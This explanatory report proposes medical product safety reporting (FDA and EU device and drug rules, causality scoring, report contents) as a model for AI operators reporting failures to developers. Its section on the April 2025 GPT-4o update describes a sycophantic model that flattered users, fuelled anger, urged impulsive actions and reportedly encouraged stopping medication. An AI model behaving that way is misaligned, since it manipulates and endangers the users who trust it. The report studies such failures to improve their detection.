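# Drug and medical device safety reporting as a model for AI operators reporting failures to developers

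## The gap between AI operators and developers, and its counterpart in medicine

Drug and medical device safety reporting collects accounts of harm and malfunction once a product is in general use, so that its manufacturer and the authorities can find problems that testing missed. Clinical trials enrol relatively few people, usually without other illnesses, so some faults appear only when large numbers of patients of every kind use the product. Doctors, hospitals, patients and manufacturers send in reports, and analysts search the databases for patterns.

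Commercial AI has a similar set of parties. The developer is the company that trains a model and supplies it to others. An operator is an organisation that runs the model in its own product or service, and an end user is a person who uses that product or is affected by it. When something goes wrong, the end user and the operator are closest to the event, but only the developer can retrain the model.

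### How a model reaches its users

Most operators of commercial models don't have a copy of the model. Their software sends text to the developer's computers and receives the model's output through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. Other operators rent access through a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

The operator then usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives along with the end user's messages. It may also connect tools, such as a search function, and supply files. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the developer wants its Claude models to behave, notes that operators often do not monitor conversations in real time and that some run automated pipelines with no human user. Operators must accept Anthropic's usage policies, and by doing so they take on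 responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms.

These additions make it hard for an outsider to recognise a failure. Anthropic gives the example of an airline whose system prompt forbids discussing current weather, even if a customer asks. A customer who is refused an answer may think the product is broken, when the airline may have intended the refusal to avoid seeming to predict delays. Operators do not always give reasons for their instructions.

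### What the developer can see

A developer's access to an operator's traffic depends on their contract. By default, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, keeps logs of API use, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Approved customers can exclude their content from these logs. Under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps no prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an extra layer of automated monitoring for these customers, from which OpenAI learns only the category and severity of an alert. The customer decides whether to share more.

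Anthropic tightened its retention rules in June 2026 and has since partly loosened them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for its most capable models, with a temporary exemption for eligible customers. Older models keep their existing settings. Many firms in regulated industries had difficulty with the rule. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* offers them an alternative in which the monitoring data can stay in the customer's own cloud account and alerts go to the customer's staff.

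When an operator uses a model through a cloud company, the developer can be left unable to see any of that use. Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division AWS, offers models from several developers, and according to AWS's *Data retention* it does not currently share customers' prompts and outputs with any of them. Some developers require human review as a condition of access, as Anthropic does for Claude Fable 5.2, and in those cases AWS does the reviewing.

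Even with full access to the traffic, developers would miss most ordinary mistakes, because they built their automated checks to find misuse. Anthropic's listed signals include attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. Such a system would have nothing to flag in a courteous, well-written answer that is wrong. Developers have some ways to study everyday use in bulk. Anthropic's Clio system, for instance, sorts batches of chat transcripts into clusters to find unexpected patterns of use. But *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that a collection of all chats yields different insights from reports that people submitted because they thought something had gone wrong.

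### An invented example: the benefits adviser

Suppose a county welfare office builds a chat adviser on a developer's model. The county subsidizes rent for households with a monthly income below $2,400, not counting a child's disability payments. A mother who earns $2,100 a month and receives $500 in disability payments for her son asks whether she qualifies. She does, but the adviser adds the two sums and tells her that $2,600 is over the limit, so she never applies.

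The mother knows her own circumstances and the answer she received, which she has no particular reason to doubt. If a caseworker corrects it six months later, she will know that the adviser was wrong and what she lost as a result, but probably not which company's model produced the answer.

The welfare office has the rules, the system prompt and, if it keeps logs, the conversation. Staff would find the error if they compared the answer with the rules, but nothing prompts them to look, because a person who does not apply leaves no rejected application. Even after finding the error, the office may struggle to explain it. The model may have misread the exclusion, the search tool may have fetched an old version of the rules, or the office's instructions may have told the model to add up all household income.

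The developer knows which version of the model was running and what changed in the last update. It also supplies many other operators, so only it could discover the same mistake in a tax assistant or an insurance product elsewhere. It may keep the text of the exchange for 30 days or not at all, but either way it doesn't know that the mother went without the subsidy. A report from the welfare office would let the developer connect that outcome to what it knows about the model. If the model was at fault, the developer could correct it for every operator at once.

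### The same roles in medicine

A hospital stands in much the same position as the welfare office. Its staff see a pump stop or a patient react badly, while the manufacturer knows the design and receives complaints from many sites. US device law has a term for such places. A user facility, in FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, is a hospital, nursing home, ambulatory surgical facility or outpatient diagnostic or treatment facility, though not a physician's office. (The FDA is the Food and Drug Administration, the US regulator of drugs and devices.)

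| Medicine | AI | What this party usually knows |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | End user | What happened to them, seldom why |
| Hospital or prescriber | Operator | How its own site uses the product, and some of the outcomes |
| Manufacturer | Developer | Design, testing and changes, plus reports from many sites |
| Regulator | No single counterpart in the United States; existing agencies cover particular uses | Whatever the law obliges others to report, across companies |

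The analogy between medicine and AI is inexact in places. A doctor chooses a drug and a dose but does not alter the tablet, whereas an operator's instructions, tools and data are part of the product the end user uses. One company can also be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is when it runs its own models in ChatGPT. Sometimes the medical and AI cases overlap. Dai and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a hospital system collects clinicians' reports about an AI scribe, software that drafts notes of appointments, and passes the patterns it finds to the scribe's developer.

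Medicine acquired its reporting duties piecemeal, often after disasters. More than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine sold without any safety testing, and in 1938 Congress began to require evidence of safety before a drug went on sale. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recount in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 obliged drug companies to report adverse reactions to the FDA. Device manufacturers and importers have had to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions since 13 December 1984, according to the FDA's *Medical Device Reporting* (2014). Hospitals had no such duty until Congress passed the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, four years after a federal survey of hospitals found that few device problems reached the FDA. From 28 November 1991, user facilities had to report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer,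 and serious injuries to the manufacturer. The law created a channel from the site of use to the manufacturer, but user facilities sent in relatively few reports, which is partly why the FDA exempted them when it made electronic filing compulsory for manufacturers and importers in 2014.

### Basic terms

An *adverse event* is harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it. A *malfunction* is a product's failure to perform as intended, even if no one is harmed. The benefits adviser malfunctioned when it counted the disability payment, and the mother's loss of her subsidy was an adverse event. If a clerk had noticed the mistake the same afternoon, there would have been a malfunction but no adverse event. An adverse event can also happen without a malfunction. For example, the adviser might correctly tell a man that he does not qualify, and a month later he loses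 his flat. Somebody may well report that harm, although the adviser worked properly.

*Passive reporting* means collecting only the events that someone chooses or is required to report. A legal duty to report does not make the method active, because the collector still waits for others to notice events and report them. Gailmard and colleagues define adverse event reporting as passive, while *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls it "proactive" but means much the same thing. Both say that anyone setting up such a scheme must specify which events count, what a report contains, who must or may send one, and who receives the information. Gailmard and colleagues add deadlines, protections for those who report, and penalties.

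*Active surveillance* means looking for events in a defined population or sample instead of waiting for reports. The welfare office would do this by drawing 500 conversations at random each month and having a caseworker check every answer against the rules.

The remaining terms concern frequency. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, such as doses given or questions answered. The *failure rate* is the number of true failures divided by exposure. The *reporting fraction* is the share of true failures that lead to a report. If every report describes a real failure and nobody reports the same one twice, then

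number of reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting fraction.

Suppose the benefits adviser answers 50,000 eligibility questions in a month and the office receives 12 complaints about wrong answers. If one failure in ten leads to a complaint, there were 120 failures, a rate of 0.24%. If only one in a hundred does, there were 1,200, a rate of 2.4%. Even with exact counts of complaints and questions, the office can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

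A cluster of complaints may still be useful. Twelve people describing the same error with disability payments would be a *signal*, a pattern in reports that suggests a new problem and should be investigated, but doesn't prove the problem exists.

### The GPT-4o episode of April 2025

One well-known failure did reach its developer quickly, and public complaints played a large part. OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users. OpenAI admitted in its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

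Before launch, the update had looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. None of the pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because the users in the trial seemed to like it. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

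Complaints spread online within days. Dai and colleagues mention posts in which ChatGPT encouraged people to stop taking their medication or endorsed conspiracy theories. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday 28 April began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

Accounts differ a little on how the company found out. Dai and colleagues credit the number of people posting about the same problem, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that the rollback came after widespread complaints. OpenAI refers more broadly to two days of monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the rollback, thanks "everyone who's spoken up about this". It is therefore hard to say how much the public posts added to what the company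 could already see in its own data.

The fault was unusually easy to discover. OpenAI was both operator and developer, so it had the traffic and the ratings. Some 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and the fault seemed to affect users of every sort. Screenshots of it were also entertaining. Dai and colleagues stress that social media brings out the kinds of problem that suit it, while many serious flaws are less "clickworthy" or affect only a small group of users.

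The benefits adviser has none of these advantages. Its error affects only families with a particular kind of income, and most of them will not know they received a wrong answer. Some may even give the answer a thumbs-up for being clear and polite. Those who find out will complain to the county, whose name is on the service, and the county may correct its own instructions without telling the developer.

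Failures of this sort raise two practical questions. The first is how people who notice a failure can get a report to the developer with enough detail for the developer to act on it. The second is what can be inferred from a collection of such reports, which is inherently incomplete, about how often the failure happens. Medicine has worked on both questions for decades, and several groups of researchers have already proposed copying its reporting systems for AI, but its record on both is mixed.

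## Who must report to whom, and how quickly

US law requires a hospital to tell a device's manufacturer when the device may have seriously injured a patient. The manufacturer must investigate and tell the FDA. The FDA's rules are in 21 CFR Part 803.

### A pump failure in a US hospital

An infusion pump feeds a drug into a vein at a set rate. Suppose one delivers morphine much too fast, and the patient stops breathing and dies on Monday 2 March 2026. A nurse looks at the pump afterwards and thinks it was running at the wrong rate.

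The hospital must report the death to both the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 work days after the day its staff became aware of it, so its report is due by Monday 16 March. The manufacturer then has 30 calendar days to report to the FDA. If it first hears of the death from the hospital on 16 March, its report is due by 15 April.

If the patient survives with brain damage, the hospital reports only to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the hospital doesn't know who made the pump. The FDA may therefore not hear of the injury until 44 days after it happened. A serious injury is one that threatens life, causes permanent impairment or damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent impairment. An injury would count if doctors had to revive the patient with an antidote, even if they sent the patient home the next morning.

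Now suppose the nurse notices the rate within a minute and stops the pump, and the patient is unharmed. The hospital does not have to tell anyone, though the FDA notes that it can report voluntarily through MedWatch, the agency's safety reporting programme. If the manufacturer learns of the malfunction, it must report it if a recurrence in that device or a similar one it sells would be likely to contribute to a death or serious injury.

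| Result of the pump fault | Hospital's duty | Manufacturer's duty |
|---|---|---|
| The patient dies | Report to the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 work days | Report to the FDA within 30 calendar days |
| The patient has a serious injury | Report to the manufacturer within 10 work days | Report to the FDA within 30 calendar days |
| The nurse stops the pump in time | None | Report to the FDA within 30 calendar days of learning of it, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |

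The manufacturer's deadline drops to 5 work days if the event requires action to prevent "an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". The manufacturer may conclude this from a trend in its own data or from a single death. The FDA can also ask in writing for 5-day reports on a particular kind of event, and the manufacturer must then send one for every similar event during the period the FDA sets.

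Each January the hospital also sends the FDA a summary of the deaths and serious injuries it reported in the previous year, with the manufacturer's name and a short description of each event. The FDA can use this summary to check whether manufacturers passed on the injuries reported to them.

Importers and distributors may stand between the manufacturer and the hospital. An importer that learns of a death or serious injury must report it to the FDA and send the manufacturer a copy. It must report dangerous malfunctions only to the manufacturer. *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), sets a deadline of 30 calendar days for both. Domestic distributors only have to keep records of complaints, because Congress dropped their reporting duty in 1997. US device law thus requires importers to report malfunctions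 to the manufacturer, but does not require this of hospitals, where most of the malfunctions happen.

### When the clock starts, and why suspicion is enough

All these deadlines run from the day an organisation "becomes aware" of an event, which may be long after it happened. A hospital becomes aware when its medical personnel obtain the information. The FDA's definition of medical personnel includes doctors, nurses, any employee whose job is to receive medical complaints or adverse event reports, and the supervisors of all these people. If a porter saw the pump racing, the deadline wouldn't start to run until he told a nurse. A manufacturer becomes aware when any of its employees does. If a sales representative hears about the death from a surgeon over lunch, the 30 days begin then, even if she doesn't tell her office.

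The information only has to "reasonably suggest" that the device caused or contributed to the harm, or may have done so. The FDA accepts opinions and observations as well as established facts, so the nurse's impression of the pump would probably be enough.

A device also counts as having "caused or contributed" if it was only a possible factor, and the FDA includes poor design, inadequate labelling and user error. If the nurse typed 50 instead of 5, the hospital should still report the death, since a confusing keypad may have led many other nurses to make the same mistake. The hospital may leave the death unreported only if it has information that would lead a qualified person, such as a physician or a biomedical engineer, reasonably to conclude that the pump played no part. It must keep that information on file.

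There are practical reasons not to wait for proof. On 2 March nobody at the hospital can show that the pump killed the patient, who was ill and may have been taking other drugs. To find out, someone would have to examine the pump and compare the event with failures elsewhere, and the manufacturer has the design documents and the other complaints. If each hospital waited for certainty, the manufacturer would never receive the scattered cases that could settle the question.

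A low threshold would deter people from reporting if a report counted as an admission of fault. Under part 803, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the hospital or its staff caused the harm, and whoever sends it can still deny that they did. The FDA cannot disclose which hospital sent a report, except in a few cases, such as when it contacts the manufacturer concerned.

The drawback of this arrangement is that the FDA receives many reports of harm that the device did not cause. Each report records a suspicion, so a hundred reports of deaths involving a pump do not establish that pump failure caused a hundred deaths.

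### What the manufacturer must investigate

The hospital must report only what it reasonably knows, including what it finds in its own documents and through reasonable follow-up within the hospital. It does not have to seek information from outside or work out why the pump failed.

eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires a device manufacturer to investigate each event, evaluate its cause, and obtain whatever information the hospital left out. The FDA treats information as "reasonably known" to a manufacturer if the company could get it by contacting the hospital or by testing the device. For example, if a hospital sends a vague form about a pump, the manufacturer can't simply forward it. It would have to ask what rate the nurse had set and what the display showed, and try to get the pump back for testing. If the hospital has already thrown the pump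 away, the company explains in its report what is missing and what it did to find it. If it later obtains missing information that was required, it has 30 calendar days to send a supplement.

A manufacturer must also evaluate each complaint it receives to decide whether it is a reportable event. The FDA defines a complaint as any written, electronic or oral communication alleging a deficiency in a device already on the market, which would include a phone call about an alarm that is too quiet. Since August 2018, some manufacturers have been able to report malfunctions to the FDA in quarterly summaries under a voluntary programme.

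Hospitals, importers and manufacturers need written procedures for spotting possible events, deciding by a standard review whether to report them, and sending the reports on time. They also keep an event file on each case, with copies of what they sent and a record of their deliberations, even when they decided not to report. A hospital keeps the file for two years from the event, and a manufacturer keeps it for two years or the expected life of the device, whichever is longer. FDA staff may inspect and copy these files, which lets them review decisions not to report.

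### The drug route

If the doctors suspect the morphine instead of the pump, the US drug rules apply, and these do not require the prescribing doctor to report anything. Health professionals and patients may report to the FDA on a voluntary form or tell the company. The legal duty begins with the company that holds the drug's approval, which must review what it learns from any source, in the United States or abroad.

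eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences* has an even lower threshold than the device rules. An adverse drug experience is any adverse event associated with the use of a drug, "whether or not considered drug related". It includes overdoses, withdrawal symptoms and any failure of the drug to have its expected effect. A painkiller that doesn't relieve pain is therefore a matter for a report even if it does no other damage, which is the nearest the drug rules come to a malfunction without injury.

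The company must send a report within 15 calendar days if the event is both serious and unexpected. Serious events include death, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's current labelling does not list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. For example, if the label mentions hepatitis and a patient's liver tissue dies, the company should treat that as unexpected. After reporting, the company must investigate promptly and report anything new within another 15 days. If it fails to find more information, it should keep a record of its attempts.

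Other events go into periodic reports, every three months for the first three years after approval and once a year after that. This gives priority to what the FDA may not know yet. Part 803 has no such test, so a device manufacturer ordinarily reports a death within 30 days even if the problem is already known. The drug rule depends on an authoritative list of known problems. A developer that wanted to copy the rule would need to publish such a list for each model and keep it up to date.

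The rule is stricter about causation when the event comes from a study the company ran after approval, and the 15-day report is due only if the company concludes there is a reasonable possibility that the drug was responsible. Researchers in a study typically record whatever happens to the participants, including many events unrelated to the drug, whereas a doctor who writes in usually has some suspicion of the drug already.

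A drug's label may name other companies besides the approval holder, such as a packer or distributor. These companies have the same 15-day duty as the approval holder, but they can meet it by sending every serious report to the holder within 5 calendar days. The holder is then responsible for reporting to the FDA. Companies must keep records for 10 years of all adverse experiences known to them, and the FDA can withdraw a drug's approval if its holder fails to keep records or make reports.

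### The European device rules

In the European Union the duties of device manufacturers are in articles 87 to 89 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017). A manufacturer reports serious incidents to the competent authority, meaning the national regulator, and has less time than in the United States:

- 2 days for a serious threat to public health
- 10 days for a death or an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health
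- 15 days for other serious incidents

The threshold is again suspicion. The manufacturer must report an incident as soon as it finds that a causal link is reasonably possible. If it can't decide whether an incident is reportable, it must still report it by the deadline. It may send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

The regulation requires member states only to "encourage and enable" health professionals, users and patients to tell the authority about suspected serious incidents, and does not oblige hospitals to report. The authority then informs the manufacturer without delay. If the manufacturer thinks the incident was not serious, it must explain why, and the authority can reject the explanation and demand a report. So a hospital's report reaches the manufacturer through the authority in Europe, but directly in the United States.

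The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would raise the 15-day limit to 30 days and keep the two shorter deadlines. The Parliament was due to vote on the simplification of the device rules in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

Article 88 covers problems too minor to report individually. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents or expected side-effects if the increase could upset the balance between the device's benefits and risks and may lead to unacceptable danger. They must state in advance how often they expect such incidents and how they will detect an increase.

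Suppose the pump company has 10,000 pumps in use and expects 20 complaints a month about pauses of a few seconds, which nurses notice and correct. One month it receives 35. If complaints arrive independently at an average of 20 a month, chance would produce 35 or more in fewer than one month in 500. This assumes that the number of pumps in use and the nurses' readiness to complain have stayed the same. No single pause would justify a report, but the increase might, because a longer pause could be dangerous for some patients. The Commission's proposal would make trend reports somewhat more common by dropping the condition about unacceptable danger.

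### Telling users about a fault

Hospitals send reports towards the manufacturer, and findings have to get back to the hospitals. The EU rules use the term *field safety corrective action* for anything a manufacturer does for safety reasons to devices already in the field, such as a repair or a recall. Except in an emergency, the manufacturer must tell the authority before starting one. It must generally also report an action taken outside the EU if it sells the same device in the EU.

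Users learn of the action from a *field safety notice*. The European Parliament and Council require the notice to identify the affected devices, explain the malfunction and its risks "without understating the level of risk", and list what users must do. The manufacturer normally shows the authority a draft first, and enters the final notice in a public electronic system.

In the United States, eCFR's *General Provisions* for part 806 requires manufacturers and importers to report certain corrections and removals of medical devices to the FDA promptly. A removal takes the device away from where it is used, while a correction leaves it there and can be a repair, a new label or extra monitoring of patients. Companies do not have to report improvements that neither reduce a health risk nor remedy a violation of the law, but they must keep records of them.

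Operators would need such notices even though an AI developer can often replace a faulty model on its own computers without asking them to do anything, because a new model does not correct the answers that the old one gave. If the developer of the benefits adviser's model discovered that the model had been miscounting disability payments since March, the welfare office would need to know the dates and the model version to search its logs for families it had wrongly turned away. The office might also have added an instruction to work around the error, which could cause new mistakes once the model changed. A notice like the European one would cover both problems.

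### The hospital's duty as a model for operators

The US hospital's duty is the most direct model for an AI operator's. Applied to the benefits adviser, it would require the welfare office to tell the developer within 10 work days of learning that the adviser may have contributed to a serious loss. The office would not have to show that the fault lay in the model rather than in the search tool or the office's own instructions. It would report what it reasonably knew, and the developer would have to request any missing information and investigate.

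A reporting deadline for operators would need a careful definition of awareness. A hospital has many trained staff who can recognise harm, while an operator may have only a small support team. If the operator also uses a chatbot to answer complaints, an end user could describe a serious failure in detail without any employee learning of it, and a deadline counted from an employee's knowledge would never begin. The rule could instead count from when the complaint arrives.

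It's also debatable whether an operator is comparable to a hospital. The FDA treats a company as a manufacturer if it changes a device's labelling before the device reaches the final user, or writes the specifications for a device that another firm makes for it. An operator that writes its own instructions, connects its own tools and sells the result under its own name is at least as much like such a company as it is like a hospital that uses a pump as delivered. On that view, it should also investigate failures itself and report malfunctions. The 5-day route in the drug rules could be a compromise, since it lets a company named on the label pass serious reports to the company best placed to investigate.

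A more serious shortcoming of the hospital duty as a model is that it covers only deaths and serious injuries. If a clerk caught the adviser's error the same afternoon and phoned the mother with the right answer, a copy of the hospital rule would not require the office to report it, even though the same error would cost another family its subsidy. Yet the developer could learn most from this kind of case, because the clerk knows the correct answer, the conversation is probably still in the logs, and there is time to fix the fault before it hurts anyone. If the office reports only after a family has lost money, the discovery may come six months later, long after a developer that keeps conversations for 30 days has deleted this one.

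Device manufacturers must report dangerous malfunctions, and they can find some through their own testing and repairs when hospitals don't report them. A developer that can't see an operator's traffic has fewer ways to find failures itself. A rule for operators would therefore do better to use the test for manufacturers and importers, and require a report of any failure that would be likely to cause serious harm if it happened again. Individual reports of the many smaller errors would overwhelm both operators and developers, so a monthly count modelled on article 88 might be enough for those.

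## What a report must contain to be useful

A manufacturer can't investigate a report without knowing which product was involved, and it can't ask for more detail without knowing who sent it. Drug regulators therefore set a minimum for what counts as a report, and the FDA asks for much more in reports about devices.

### The minimum for a drug, and the fields for a device

The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) adopts an international standard for drug reports. A company can submit a case to a regulator only if it has four things:

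- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- at least one suspected drug
- at least one adverse event, or another observation such as an overdose

"Identifiable" means the company has reason to believe a particular person exists. The patient's age, sex or initials are enough, and the reporter can stay anonymous if the company knows he or she is real. A social media username is not enough. A letter stating that "twenty patients" felt dizzy is not enough either, until the company can connect the dizziness to a specific patient. The reporting deadline runs from the day the company has all four elements.

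A report can meet this standard and still contain almost no information about the cause. Device reports need more detail because two pumps of the same model may come from different batches, and only one batch may be faulty. eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what information must I submit* lists the model, lot and serial numbers, the unique device identifier on the label, who was operating the device, and any conditions in the room that may have affected it. The manufacturer must also state whether it received the device back and what its examination found, or why it did not examine the device.

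A lot number is useful even when the device is lost or ruined. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) gives the example of a balloon catheter that would not deflate during surgery. The surgeon had to pierce the balloon, and the catheter was too damaged to test. The manufacturer tested samples it had kept from the same lot and found that the material's stiffness was outside specifications.

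### Intake, duplicates and coding

The FDA's drug database receives nearly two million reports a year from companies and several hundred thousand from the public (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022, *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance*). Drug company staff first check each report for the four elements. They keep the reporter's own words and label any opinions they add as their own.

They then look for duplicates. A patient and her doctor may both report the same reaction, or the doctor may tell both the company and the regulator. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module VI Addendum I* (2017) cites a check of 141 reports in the FDA's database that linked quinine to a shortage of platelets, the blood cells that help stop bleeding. Researchers identified 20% of the reports as duplicates. Common statistical screens can flag a drug after as few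 as three reports, so one or two duplicates can produce a false alarm.

Software for the EU database groups reports by country, sex and age and then scores how alike they are. A person has to confirm each match, because two babies vaccinated at the same clinic on the same day may both get a sore arm, and their reports will look almost identical. When the agency confirms a duplicate, it merges the reports into a master case, which preserves details that only one reporter knew. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the value of combining sources in aviation, where air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in a US database of aircraft collisions with wildlife and added information to another 7% that other sources had also reported.

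Next, staff translate the account into standard terms. For drugs they use MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which groups specific terms under broader ones. An analyst can search by a broader term to find cases that different people coded differently.

Device reports use IMDRF's codes, which come in seven groups: the problem observed, the component involved, the patient's symptoms, the effect on the patient's health, the type of investigation, its findings and its conclusion. In one of IMDRF's worked examples, an AI system missed pneumonia in a 73-year-old with lung disease. The observed problem gets the code for a false negative result, and the conclusion gets a code for a cause traced to AI training. Because the problem and its cause have separate codes, a hospital can code what it saw before anyone knows why it happened. The fault appeared only with version 2.3 of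 the software, but none of the codes in the example identifies a version, so an analyst who searched by code alone would miss the link to that version.

Codes for missing information also distinguish unknown facts from fields left blank by mistake. Coding errors matter most when manufacturers report in bulk. As Li (2022) explains, a quarterly summary gives the number of malfunctions for one combination of brand, model and problem codes, so a wrong code puts a malfunction in the wrong summary. The vocabulary also needs maintenance. IMDRF (2026) received 380 change requests for its latest update and accepted 128.

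Staff decide whether the event was serious. A reaction counts as "life-threatening" only if it put the patient at risk of death at the time, not if it might have killed had it been more severe. Staff follow up first on cases that are both serious and unexpected. The European Medicines Agency advises companies to send specific questions, preferably on a form designed for the type of event.

### Judging whether the drug was the cause

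The Naranjo score is a common way to judge whether a drug caused a reaction in a single case. An assessor answers ten questions and adds up the points, giving zero for any unknown answer. Suppose a 62-year-old woman takes quinine for leg cramps and notices bruises after a week. A blood test shows very few platelets. She stops the quinine and her count recovers within days. Two months later she takes a leftover tablet, and the count falls again. Her doctors find no other explanation.

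| Question | Yes | No | Quinine case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
| Did it begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Yes, +2 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or received an antidote? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Yes, +2 |
| Could something else have caused it on its own? | −1 | +2 | No, +2 |
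| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | Not tried, 0 |
| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug in the body? | +1 | 0 | Not tested, 0 |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose, or milder with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | Unknown, 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to this or a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | No, 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | Yes, +1 |

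The total is 9. A score of 9 or more means the drug was a definite cause, 5 to 8 probable, 1 to 4 possible, and 0 or less doubtful. If the woman had never taken the leftover tablet, the score would be 7, or probable. If she had also had an infection that could lower platelets by itself, the score would drop to 4, or possible.

Stopping and restarting a drug is informative because it lets doctors compare the patient with herself, while her age, genes and other illnesses stay much the same. A passing illness might happen to end just as she stops the drug, but it's much less likely to come back just as she restarts it. However, doctors can seldom justify giving a drug again after a serious reaction, and if the patient has died or the damage is permanent, they can't learn anything from either step.

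The score makes assessors more consistent. When two physicians and four pharmacists judged 63 suspected reactions without it, they agreed 38% to 63% of the time, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.21 to 0.40. Medical Algorithms' *adverse drug reaction probability scale* reports a kappa of 0.69 to 0.86 with the score. But assessors can agree and still be wrong. NCBI, a US government centre for biomedical information, considers the score of limited use for liver damage, partly because it gives no special weight to how long the injury took to appear. Ball and Dal Pan report that expert judgement is still the main method of assessment.

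Some reports cannot be assessed by any method. The WHO's causality categories include "unassessable", which Qinecsa's *PV Glossary* defines as a report with insufficient or contradictory information that nobody can supplement or verify. A complaint about an AI product that consists of one cropped screenshot would often fall into this category.

### What an AI report needs

Most of the medical fields have a counterpart in AI.

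| Medical report | AI report |
|---|---|
| Model, lot and serial number | Exact model version, time of use, and the service through which the operator reached the model |
| Dose or device settings | Sampling settings |
| Directions given to the patient or nurse | System instructions |
| Other drugs or devices in use | Tool calls with their results, and retrieved documents |
| Description of the event, with test results | Full transcript, with the correct answer if known |
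| Harm to the patient | Outcome for the end user |
| Device returned for examination | Saved case that the developer can run again |
| No field in the US device report | Number of comparable tasks run |

A language model produces text in small pieces. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A sampling setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely piece. Because the choice is usually random, the same question can get a right answer once and a wrong one later, even if nobody has changed anything.

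A report is more useful if it includes the correct answer, because the developer may not know it. In the hospital scheme described by Dai and colleagues, clinicians' reports about an AI scribe include the scribe's text and the edit history, so the developer can see what the clinician changed.

The exposure is the number of comparable tasks. A hospital may not know how many times it has used a pump, but an operator can often count tasks from its logs. For the benefits adviser, the comparable tasks are the questions that mention a child's disability payments, a small part of the 50,000 questions it answers in a month.

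AI reports also need a clear rule on duplicates. Software engineers often call two reports duplicates if they describe the same bug, but in drug safety, reports are duplicates only if they describe the same event in the same patient. If an AI adviser misleads two families in the same way, a developer that closes the second report as a duplicate undercounts the cases. An identifier for each conversation would make real duplicates easy to find.

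### Rerunning a saved case

An AI developer can repeat an event as often as it likes without harming anyone, which doctors rarely can. Suppose the welfare office has saved the mother's question, its own instructions and the page of rules that the search tool fetched. The office runs the case 100 times as saved. Then it replaces its instructions with a plain request to answer from the rules, and runs the case another 100 times. Finally, it also replaces the fetched page with a copy of the current rules. The table shows invented results and what they would suggest.

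| Wrong answers per 100: case as saved | Plain instructions | Plain instructions and current rules | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | 38 | 40 | The model misreads the exclusion |
| 41 | 2 | 1 | The office's instructions cause the error |
| 41 | 39 | 1 | The search tool fetched the wrong page |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The failure is rare, the model has changed, or the record is incomplete |

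The last test has to include the county's rules. Without them the model would have to guess, and a wrong guess wouldn't show how well it reads. The office should also replay the saved results of any tool calls rather than run the tools again, since a search may now return a different page and a payment tool might pay someone twice.

Real results may be mixed. If plain instructions cut the wrong answers from 41 to 15, the model would have a weakness that the office's wording made worse, and both the office and the developer would have something to fix.

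Because a model's output varies randomly, a single rerun proves little. A fault that occurs 2% of the time has a 13% chance of not appearing in 100 runs, yet if 640 families a month asked such a question, the fault would mislead about 13 of them. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it, because a developer's computers process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change a word. Mistakes in long tasks are even harder to reproduce. If an AI agent makes its mistake at the fortieth step, a rerun may take a different path at the third and never reach the same situation, so the operator needs to save the state just before the mistake.

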